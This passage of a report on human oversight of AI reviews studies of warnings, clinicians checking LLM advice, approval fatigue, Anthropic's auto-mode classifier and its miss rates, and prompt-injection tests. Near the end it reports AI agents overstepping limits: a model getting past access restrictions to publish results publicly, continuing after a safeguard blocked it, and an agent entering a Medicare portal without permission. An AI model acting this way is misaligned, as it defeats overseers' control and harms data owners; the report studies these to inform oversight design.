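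Overstating the system's confidence may do more harm than understating it. Warren and colleagues' interviewees mostly found a right answer with low confidence confusing but acceptable, while a wrong answer with high confidence would put them off the tool. This favours showing when the system is unsure and leaving out labels such as "high confidence". But a supervisor may take the absence of a warning as approval, so the screen should also list what the software has not checked.

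Warnings can also become too frequent to be useful. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), using a well-calibrated signal to cut the error rate of released answers from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the correct answers. If an authority flagged those answers instead of discarding them, at least 600 of every 1,000 answers would have a warning, and staff would quite possibly stop reading the warnings.

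These experiments provide little evidence about how professionals who use a system regularly would respond to warnings. Kim and colleagues' participants took a median of about 20 minutes to answer eight questions, and the researchers note that people may behave differently when they use a system repeatedly. Most participants in the experiments were laypeople, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded anyone with a medical job. A professional might notice errors without a warning, or might start dismissing warnings without reading them within a week.

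The authority can limit warnings by flagging only the most doubtful tenth of answers, but more wrong answers will then appear without a warning. For letters to firms, requiring a check of every answer would make more sense.

Vendors may have little reason to add warnings that work. Models may sound overconfident because developers train them on human preferences, and people prefer answers that sound certain. Hedging can also make a product less attractive. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people's willingness to use the system was 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges, 3.25 with no hedges and 3.36 with impersonal hedges. The impersonal hedges improved accuracy less than the first-person ones.

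Despite commercial pressure against hedging, Microsoft's design guidance *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and asks developers to test them with a system's actual users. An authority has more influence over this than an individual chatbot user because it can require such tests in the contract and judge the vendor by missed errors instead of staff satisfaction.

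### What a supervisor's screen could show

These results favour a short answer, a source the supervisor can open, and a warning that tells her what to check. In the Article 40 example, suppose the assistant finds the rule but not the firm's existing debt. The screen could show:

> Article 40 limits the firm's total debt to €1 million. The amount of its existing debt is missing and needs to be checked before choosing between 75% and 100%.

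With this notice, the supervisor knows which document to get, whereas a score of 60% would only be a reason to be careful. The sufficiency check described earlier gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so a language model would have to write the "missing" line, and it could name the wrong thing. No experiment described here tested such a notice, and one related result is discouraging. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. The study measured reliance with a questionnaire, however, so a notice might still change what people look up.

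The outage question is harder because the assistant has no information that an amendment exists. A permanent line saying "later amendments not checked" would be accurate but would be a blanket warning. If the software can compare its documents with an official register, it can show a specific notice only when something is missing, such as "The register lists a 2025 amendment that is not in this collection." This requires an up-to-date register but doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

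If the collection contains both the circular and the amendment, the screen could instead show that their deadlines differ. After their experiment on explanations, Kim and colleagues suggested that software detect and highlight inconsistencies, but did not test this.

An authority could compare these notices with a general warning, using past questions whose answers its experts have settled. Half of the supervisors would see the specific notices and half the general warning, and the authority would record which answers they accepted, what they finally decided and how long they took. Repeating the test after three months of daily use would show whether they still read the notices.

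## Clinicians reviewing AI advice

Most participants in the experiments on explanations and warnings were laypeople answering questions outside their field. In some medical trials, clinicians get a language model's advice on their own kind of work and keep the final decision, as supervisors would. These trials differ in whether the clinician checks the model's answer or the model checks the clinician's initial decision.

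### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Qazi and colleagues describe no retrieval step, so the study tested a model's advice rather than source links.

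Three graders scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. The average was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted gap of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the final diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted gap of 18.3 points. In the flawed-advice group, three of the six recommendations were wrong, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average, or 28 points for reasoning. Flawed advice lowered scores even though the physicians had been trained, but the trial can't show whether training helped because every participant received it.

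Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, but some of it may simply come from receiving less good advice. The control group had correct advice on six cases and the other group on only three. A physician who misses a diagnosis after reading a wrong recommendation may not have ignored any evidence, because they might have missed it without AI too. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects.

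Applying the formula for errors left after review to the trial gives a rough estimate, assuming that both groups did equally well on unaltered cases. On that assumption, the physicians with flawed advice scored about 62% on the three altered cases, so d, the share of errors corrected, is 0.62. The control group lost 9.5% of the points despite correct advice, so f, the share of right answers made wrong, is 0.095. With half of the advice wrong, 24% of the final diagnoses are wrong, compared with 50% if the physicians had accepted all the advice. But if only 5% of the advice were wrong, the same reviewers would leave about 11% of diagnoses wrong, more than twice the AI's own error rate. Review reduces errors only when the AI's error rate is above about 13%, or 15% if the calculation uses the adjusted gap.

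These figures are shares of points rather than of cases, because a clinically reasonable alternative earned half marks, according to the trial's entry on MedPath. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The others could not follow a wrong recommendation or benefit from a right one, so reviewers who read every answer would probably have a lower d and a lower f.

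Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. An authority could therefore expect its senior staff to catch more errors than its new recruits, but probably not to catch most errors. The study did not test a language model, and its suggestions were wrong much more often than a useful product's would be.

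*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a second Pakistani trial, tested a remedy. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

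This result is more encouraging than most of those for laypeople, perhaps because the ratings came from other models, which do not share all of ChatGPT's mistakes. But another model may spot planted errors more easily than natural ones, which several models may share. The trial also can't show how much of the gain came from the benchmark figure and how much from the traffic light.

In ordinary practice, clinicians may also copy less of what a model writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) looked for signs of copying in a real-world trial of a chatbot used before specialist visits. A classifier could hardly distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. The paper reasonably treats this as evidence against direct copying, but the result also suggests that the chatbot barely changed what the physicians decided.

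### An assistant that checks the clinician

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where patients are seen by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied Penda's AI assistant, AI Consult, in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics (the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579). Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians in each clinic access to it.

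The clinician works as usual, and when she finishes typing in an important field of the patient's record, such as the notes, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that she may open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she may keep her decision. The prompt contains a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of what deserves each colour. Korom and colleagues describe no retrieval step here either. Clinicians had to ask for feedback in an earlier version, which they used in only about 60% of visits.

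A panel of 108 physicians graded a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Type of error | Visits with an error, no tool | Visits with an error, tool | Relative reduction | Reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

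(The error rates are approximate. They follow from the reported relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. All columns except the last refer to the main period.)

The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14. The formula applies here with the roles reversed, since clinicians make the errors and the tool reviews their decisions. If the tool never led a clinician to replace a right diagnosis with a wrong one, it led clinicians to correct about one wrong diagnosis in six. That share is far smaller than the 62% for the physicians in Pakistan, but it is an improvement over clinicians working alone, and the trial in Pakistan can't show such an improvement.

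Errors were less common after a green tick than after a yellow or red response, but they still occurred often. The panel found an error in the diagnosis in 21% of cases where the last response was green, 35% where it was yellow and 46% where it was red. For treatment, the shares were 34%, 54% and 68%, so a clinician who took a green tick as approval would be wrong about one treatment in three. For tests, the colour was barely related to whether the panel found an error.

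At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a serious (red) alert unresolved, both among clinicians with the tool and among those whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues to coach the others, discussed real cases in training sessions, and showed clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The larger error reductions in the main period suggest that these measures helped, but they can't explain all of the improvement, because Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month.

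An authority should be careful about copying the peer comparison. A clinician who rightly rejects a red alert gets a worse score than one who accepts it, so the measure could lead people to agree with the tool. The count, like the approval rates the Financial Stability Board wants firms to track, is useful only if somebody also checks which alerts were right.

Clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 for the others. The extra time comes to roughly an hour per diagnostic error avoided, although other errors also fell. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, and the panel graded the notes rather than the care. Some of the improvement, particularly in history-taking, may therefore be better record-keeping. Two panel members often disagreed on whether a visit contained an error, but they didn't know which group each visit came from, so their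 disagreement probably made the difference between the groups less clear rather than creating it.

Patients whose clinicians had the tool did not report clearly better results. About 3.8% said they were not feeling better after eight days, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for follow-up. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor measure of quality, because those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in its analysis.

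### Patients' results in the 2026 trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later tested outcomes more rigorously in the same network. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to hospital or emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

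Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failure was more common with the tool in the raw figures but less common after adjustment, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics; one clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

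The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could miss a smaller benefit. Their central estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The language model costs $0.04 per patient, so at that rate each failure avoided would cost $8, not counting the clinicians' time or the software. The tool might therefore be worth using even though the trial did not show that it works.

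Expert grading again favoured the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool, both for diagnosis and for the treatment plan. The title of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reflects this secondary result rather than the main one. Both results can be true because most of what graders call an error apparently does no harm that anyone notices within two weeks. The earlier panel had found treatment errors in more than half of visits, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in this trial. Supervisors have a worse version of this problem, because the harm from an unsuitable measure may take years to appear. Most tests will therefore have to use graded decisions as their practical outcome.

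Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72%. Underreliance was a larger problem here than overreliance, which was the worry in Pakistan. Unlike in the earlier study, nobody coached or rewarded clinicians for using the tool. However, the experts probably judged from written records, so they may have missed reasons that clinicians did not write down.

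### Judging first and checking second

The two designs differ in what happens when the AI fails. In the Article 40 example, a supervisor who receives the finished answer "75%" has to find a reason to doubt it, and if she finds none, the bank holds too little capital. A colleague who first works out that the loan counts in full, and then sees "75%" on the screen, knows at once that one of the two answers is wrong. If the tool shows nothing, the colleague still has her own answer, so the decision is no worse than it would have been without the tool, unless she has come to rely on it to catch her mistakes.

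This protects only against mistakes that the person and the tool don't share. If both rely on the 2021 circular without the amendment, they will arrive at the same wrong deadline, and the green tick may make the supervisor more confident in it. If she knows about the amendment but the tool doesn't include it, the tool will raise a false alarm. She can dismiss it in a minute, provided she trusts the document on her desk more than the red window.

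The Pakistani and Kenyan trials don't show which order is better, because they differ in much more than the order. Half of the advice was wrong in one, compared with about 4% of the red alerts in the other. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders more directly in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, which gave 70 clinicians diagnostic cases. The AI gave its opinion before the clinician did in one group, and afterwards in another. In both groups, the AI then wrote a synthesis of where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed.

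Everett and colleagues found that clinicians were 85% accurate when they saw the AI's advice first and 82% accurate when they judged first, compared with 75% for clinicians who used conventional resources. With so few clinicians, the three-point gap between the two orders could well be chance. It also makes sense that seeing good advice early does no harm, since judging first should help mainly when the advice is wrong. The result therefore doesn't contradict the argument for judging first, but that argument still rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

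According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the AI in the trial tended to repeat the clinician's view when it answered second, despite instructions to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses matched the AI's in 48% of cases when the AI answered second and in 3% when it answered first. A second opinion that copies the first can be mistaken for independent confirmation. An authority that wants an independent check should have the software answer before it receives the supervisor's conclusion, and show her that answer only after she has written her own. AI Consult reads the clinician's notes and diagnosis, so it may have the same weakness.

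Supervisors who judge first also lose most of the time the tool could save. A retrieval assistant saves time by reading the circulars for the supervisor, whereas clinicians with AI Consult did all their usual work and, in the first study, took longer over it. Judging first therefore suits work that supervisors would do anyway and where mistakes have serious consequences, such as findings and letters to firms. For a quick internal question, a supervisor could at least write down which fact decides the answer, such as the firm's total debt, before she opens the tool's reply. None of these trials tested this.

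### Compared with the better of the two

Reviewers can make a good system worse outside medicine too. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. The search covered January 2020 to June 2023, according to the Living Library. Each experiment had to measure the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, so that the combination could be compared with whichever did better alone.

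On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, which would put an average combined result at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results. The combinations did worse on tasks that required a decision and better on tasks that involved creating content. MIT Sloan adds that combinations are also more likely to succeed where people working alone outperform the AI alone. This fits the formula, since someone who knows more than the system corrects many of its errors and spoils few of its right answers.

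Requiring people and AI together to outperform the better of the two alone is a strict test. In an example from *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024), AI alone detected fake reviews with 73% accuracy, and the results were worse when people made the final decision. If people alone had scored 60% and the combination 70%, the test would still have counted the combination as a loss. The Kenyan studies used an easier test, comparing people with the tool to people without it. That comparison is more useful to an authority that would never let the AI decide alone.

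Most of these experiments must also have used older kinds of AI, such as programs that output a category or a score, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Such a program usually gives a person little to check, and a retrieval assistant that shows the right passage might do better. The problem has not disappeared with language models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model improves physicians' diagnoses. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports that physicians in that study who had GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than those with conventional resources, although the model did well alone. It also notes that later studies found larger benefits when physicians had training in AI or a workflow designed for collaboration.

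Most supervisory questions call for decisions, the type of task for which the meta-analysis found losses. Drafting a report is closer to creating content. An authority might therefore gain more from letting staff rework an AI draft than from asking them to accept or reject an AI verdict, but it would have to test this, because a draft can also contain a verdict.

### Reasons for review other than accuracy

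Even if a reviewer adds more errors than she removes, an authority may have good reasons to keep her, including accountability. If a letter wrongly accuses a firm, an official has to explain how it happened and bear the consequences, which software cannot do. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes automation bias as an improper transfer of responsibility from the professional to the system, either by following wrong advice or by failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. Someone who signs a letter without understanding the reasons in it has already made that transfer, so accountability requires a reviewer who can defend the decision, and a record of approvals is not enough.

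Legitimacy is a separate reason for human review. The law gives an authority and its officials the power to penalise a firm, and the firm can reasonably expect that someone with this power has considered its side. It might object to a penalty that no person had considered, even if the penalty was correct. This argument is strongest for decisions that affect someone's rights. It gives little support to requiring a person to approve every search or internal summary.

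Keeping a reviewer for these benefits can lead to more errors. With the rough figures from Pakistan and a system that is wrong 5% of the time, it means about six more wrong decisions in 100. An authority might accept that for withdrawing a licence, where it owes the firm a human decision, and then try to reduce the errors with better reviewers or a second check. It should not justify the review by claiming that it makes decisions more accurate.

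The reviewer may also know things that the system does not. This can make the reviewer's judgment more accurate, but tests with written cases can't measure that benefit because everything relevant is already on the page. Michigan Public (2026) reports on Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who listened to an infant with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, a sign of a possible heart defect. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her, but only someone in the room could have heard the sound. Korom and colleagues also report that in some of the incidents Penda investigated, the tool could not have helped because the necessary detail was never in the record or the patient had left early.

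Clinicians can check AI advice by examining the patient, and supervisors may be able to check it against what they learn by phone. For example, the incident database might show that a large payment firm reported its outage after six hours, two hours late. But the supervisor remembers that the firm's head of operations called her within the first hour, and that she told him to send the form once the system was running again. An agent that reads only the database would flag the firm for reporting late, and a reviewer with only the same database would have no reason to overrule it.

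## People approving the actions of AI agents

The supervisor who remembers the phone call can prevent a false accusation against the large payment firm only if the agent needs her approval before it sends the letter. Few authorities use agents yet, so most of the evidence on approvals comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale. Much of it comes from one company, Anthropic, and concerns its own coding agent, Claude Code.

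### Permission prompts and their alternatives

A language model deletes a file or sends an email by writing a request that the software around it carries out. A permission prompt is a pause between these two steps, when the software shows the user the exact command and waits for her approval before running it. If she refuses, the model receives the refusal and usually tries something else. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent by default asks before every file change and every operating system command, so a user can't start a large task and walk away.

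In the outage example, the supervisor could approve the agent's plan beforehand and then let it find the late firms and write to them. She could stop a bad approach early this way, but she wouldn't catch the agent later retrieving the wrong deadline, because the step "compare each report with the deadline" would still look right in the plan. Alternatively, she could let the agent search and draft freely and approve only what is risky or irreversible, as the official triggers for approval suggest, which here means sending the letters.

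Another option is to watch the agent and interrupt when something looks wrong. That works for a ten-minute search, but not for an email, which is sent in a second. Finally, a second program could review every action and pass the doubtful ones to her. The authority then has to decide whether those actions wait for her answer or go ahead in the meantime.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. An authority that requires approval of every action should therefore check whether its tool lets staff skip approval.

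### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests, and the August 2026 announcement gives the share as 97%. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them.

Users who approve 97% of an agent's commands may well be approving them without reading them, but the approval rate alone can't show this. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, so these users are rejecting far more commands than safety requires. Their rejections could include all of the harmful commands or none of them. Anthropic also reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they do read the plans. But people can reject a plan because they would have done the job differently, and they seldom have a similar reason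 to reject a command that lists files.

Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic recruited them through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, described below, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

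The testers mostly caught commands that the automated check would have caught anyway. The check let 116 commands through, and the testers caught only six of those. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, the share of blocked commands would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with repeated prompts wearing people out, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. The testers had none of their own files at stake, and Anthropic ran the comparison to support a product it was about to make the default. Supervisors would also be reading letters, which are easier for them to judge than commands are for many programmers. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for supervisors, but the drop over a session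 is a good reason to keep the number of prompts small.

### How the automatic mode decides

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automated check. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans, and that administrators of large organisations would get an email before the change reached them. An authority with a large-organisation contract should decide how it will respond before that email arrives.

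Anthropic describes three levels of agent actions. Actions that change nothing, such as reading and searching files, run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run unchecked, because the user can reverse them. Everything else, including commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is also a language model. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If that judgement is to block, it reassesses the action with more reasoning.

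| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With the second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but more than doubles the number of oversteps missed, which are actions that serve the user's goal but go beyond what she authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

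These figures can replace the guesses in the earlier example of an authority whose agents take 10,000 actions a day, 100 of them harmful. At Anthropic's rates, the classifier would block 83 of the harmful actions and let 17 through. It would also block about 40 harmless actions, after which Claude usually finds another way. In the earlier example, people had to confirm each alert and dismissed many real ones by mistake, so 46 harmful actions got through. Most of the improvement comes from auto mode's blocks standing without anyone's confirmation, since the earlier monitor flagged slightly more of the harmful actions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user.

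In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A supervisor who tells an agent to "deal with the late firms" might want it to draft letters or to send them. The classifier sometimes treats such vague requests as permission, although it is not supposed to.

A larger problem for supervision is that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the documents the agent has read. Anthropic left these out partly so that hidden instructions in a document couldn't influence the decision. As a result, if the supervisor has asked for letters to all late firms, a letter that applies the four-hour limit to a small firm looks fully authorised. The classifier checks only permission, so somebody else has to check whether the letter is accurate.

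Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety software flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode. The comparison leaves out how often the software flagged each kind of session. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, for example, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at about seven sessions in 10,000 compared with six.

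Outside firms ran some of the tests. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection attacks, ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Even with the checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so most of the resistance seems to come from the models rather than the checks. The safety company Apollo Research used attacks designed to find the classifier's weaknesses, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

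All these figures come from Anthropic's own publications. The company concedes that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

People change how they oversee an agent as they get used to it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

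Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, or from in the loop to on the loop in the terms used here. This is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who distrust the agent probably stop using it long before their 750th session.

The reasons for interrupting also have little to do with danger. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The interruption rate therefore reflects how often people steer the agent more than how often they prevent harm. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, which is easy to watch, but the longest turns ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people are likely to watch a screen for that long.

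Claude also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did this more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is a useful form of abstention, although Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not ask at the right moments.

The same publication analyzed nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where a mistake is probably harder to notice. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the real figures for involvement are probably lower.

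Programmers can approve fewer of an agent's actions because they can check the result afterwards. After an agent has worked unsupervised for an hour, they can run the program and see whether it does what it should. A supervisor can't test 50 finished letters this way and has to look up the rules to check them. Anthropic expects the shift away from approvals to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking the work takes the same expertise as doing it.

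### Editing plans and checking steps

Approving a plan may be an efficient compromise, because the user makes one decision instead of many. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent had six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, including exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip. It wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action.

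Some participants could edit the plan. Some could check each action before it ran, and approve, comment on or replace it. Others could do both, and the rest could do neither.

| What people could change | Correct results, all tasks | Currency (flawed plan) | Alarm (good plan) | Trip (good plan, faulty execution) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Actions | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
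| Plan | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Plan and actions | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

The differences in overall results were not statistically significant, but individual tasks show what went wrong. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one. Most people who could have split the step didn't, even though a tutorial had explained that each step allows one action.

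In the alarm task, the plan was right from the start, and editing made it worse. Without human involvement, 95% of the results were correct, compared with 75% when people could edit the plan but not the actions. In the formula for errors left after review, this means the editors turned about a fifth of the correct results into wrong ones.

For the trip, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who checked each action did better than those who couldn't, but more than three quarters of those who checked still ended up with a wrong result, even though the mismatch was visible.

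Most of these reviewers made changes. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one plan, and of the 124 who could check actions, 114 changed at least one action. Frequent changes are therefore no better evidence of good review than frequent approvals. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, but that doesn't show that they review well, because nobody has reported how many of the rejected plans were bad.

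People who couldn't edit the flawed plans said they trusted them 79% to 97% of the time, depending on the task, which He and colleagues attribute to the plans' plausible, orderly appearance. Their measure slightly overstates misplaced trust, because it includes trust in a credit card plan that led to the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. But participants trusted the currency plan about as readily, even though it never worked.

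The paper concludes that involving people in execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning, but the support for this is modest. Checking actions lowered the share of correct results by one percentage point when people couldn't edit the plan and raised it by nine when they could, partly because it let them repair the damage from their edits. Involvement also took more mental effort and left people less confident.

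Current agents make far fewer of the mistakes that GPT-3.5-turbo made, so a reviewer today would have fewer bad plans to repair and more good plans that she could make worse. But the participants were laypeople, who earned an extra five pence for each good plan or correct result. A supervisor who knows the rules would probably do less harm. She might do even less if she couldn't edit plans herself and could only reject them, give a reason and have the agent rewrite them, but the experiment didn't test this.

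### What approval costs

Human oversight accounted for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent, and the language model for only 20% to 25%, according to *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by a technology officer at the database company MongoDB. The article attributes the figures to the consultancy McKinsey but doesn't name the publication or explain the calculation, so they are too poorly supported for an authority to use in a budget.

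It can make its own estimate instead. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each prompt. Reviewing 1,000 actions takes 2.8 hours. If she catches 13.6% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did, she stops about one harmful action for every 20 hours of review.

If she approves only the irreversible actions, which make up 0.8% of the total, she has eight decisions to make instead of 1,000. At two minutes each, which is enough time to open a source, that takes 16 minutes. An authority's agent may well have a higher share of irreversible actions, particularly if it writes to firms. Even at 5%, reading them all would take 100 minutes, still less than clicking through all 1,000 actions.

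The Business Times piece sensibly argues that a bank should be able to say what risk each checkpoint controls. It also accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.

### When each step looks acceptable

Reviewers who took more care would still miss some harm, because it may come from a combination of steps. For example, an agent might ask to open a shared folder, copy a table into a draft, and attach the draft to a letter. Each request is ordinary, so a supervisor might approve all three, even if the table contains another firm's confidential figures and sending the letter would leak them.

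OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes incidents involving a model built to work by itself for very long periods, which the company let some staff use under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, its user had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but it spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access and published the results on a public website. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was supposed to solve, and continued after a safeguard had blocked it.

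OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour, and the company concluded that checking actions one by one was no longer enough. It paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs and added a monitor that follows the whole run. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who then decides whether to resume it.

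OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It gives no counts or false-alarm rate, so readers cannot compare the monitor with Anthropic's classifier. OpenAI rated every action the monitor missed as low severity, including a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop. The command did no damage only because it timed out. An authority should rate such an event by the damage the command could have done.

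A person still makes the final decision and now has to judge several hours of an agent's work at once. The reviewer needs a short account of what the agent was trying to do and which restriction it ran into, and this account should not come from the agent.

### The Medicare portal

When OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, it had not yet noticed that one of its agents had entered an Australian government website without permission a month earlier. The agent was researching public spending on health. After it failed to get non-public data from one government body, it took both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the dates from documents tabled in parliament.

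| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
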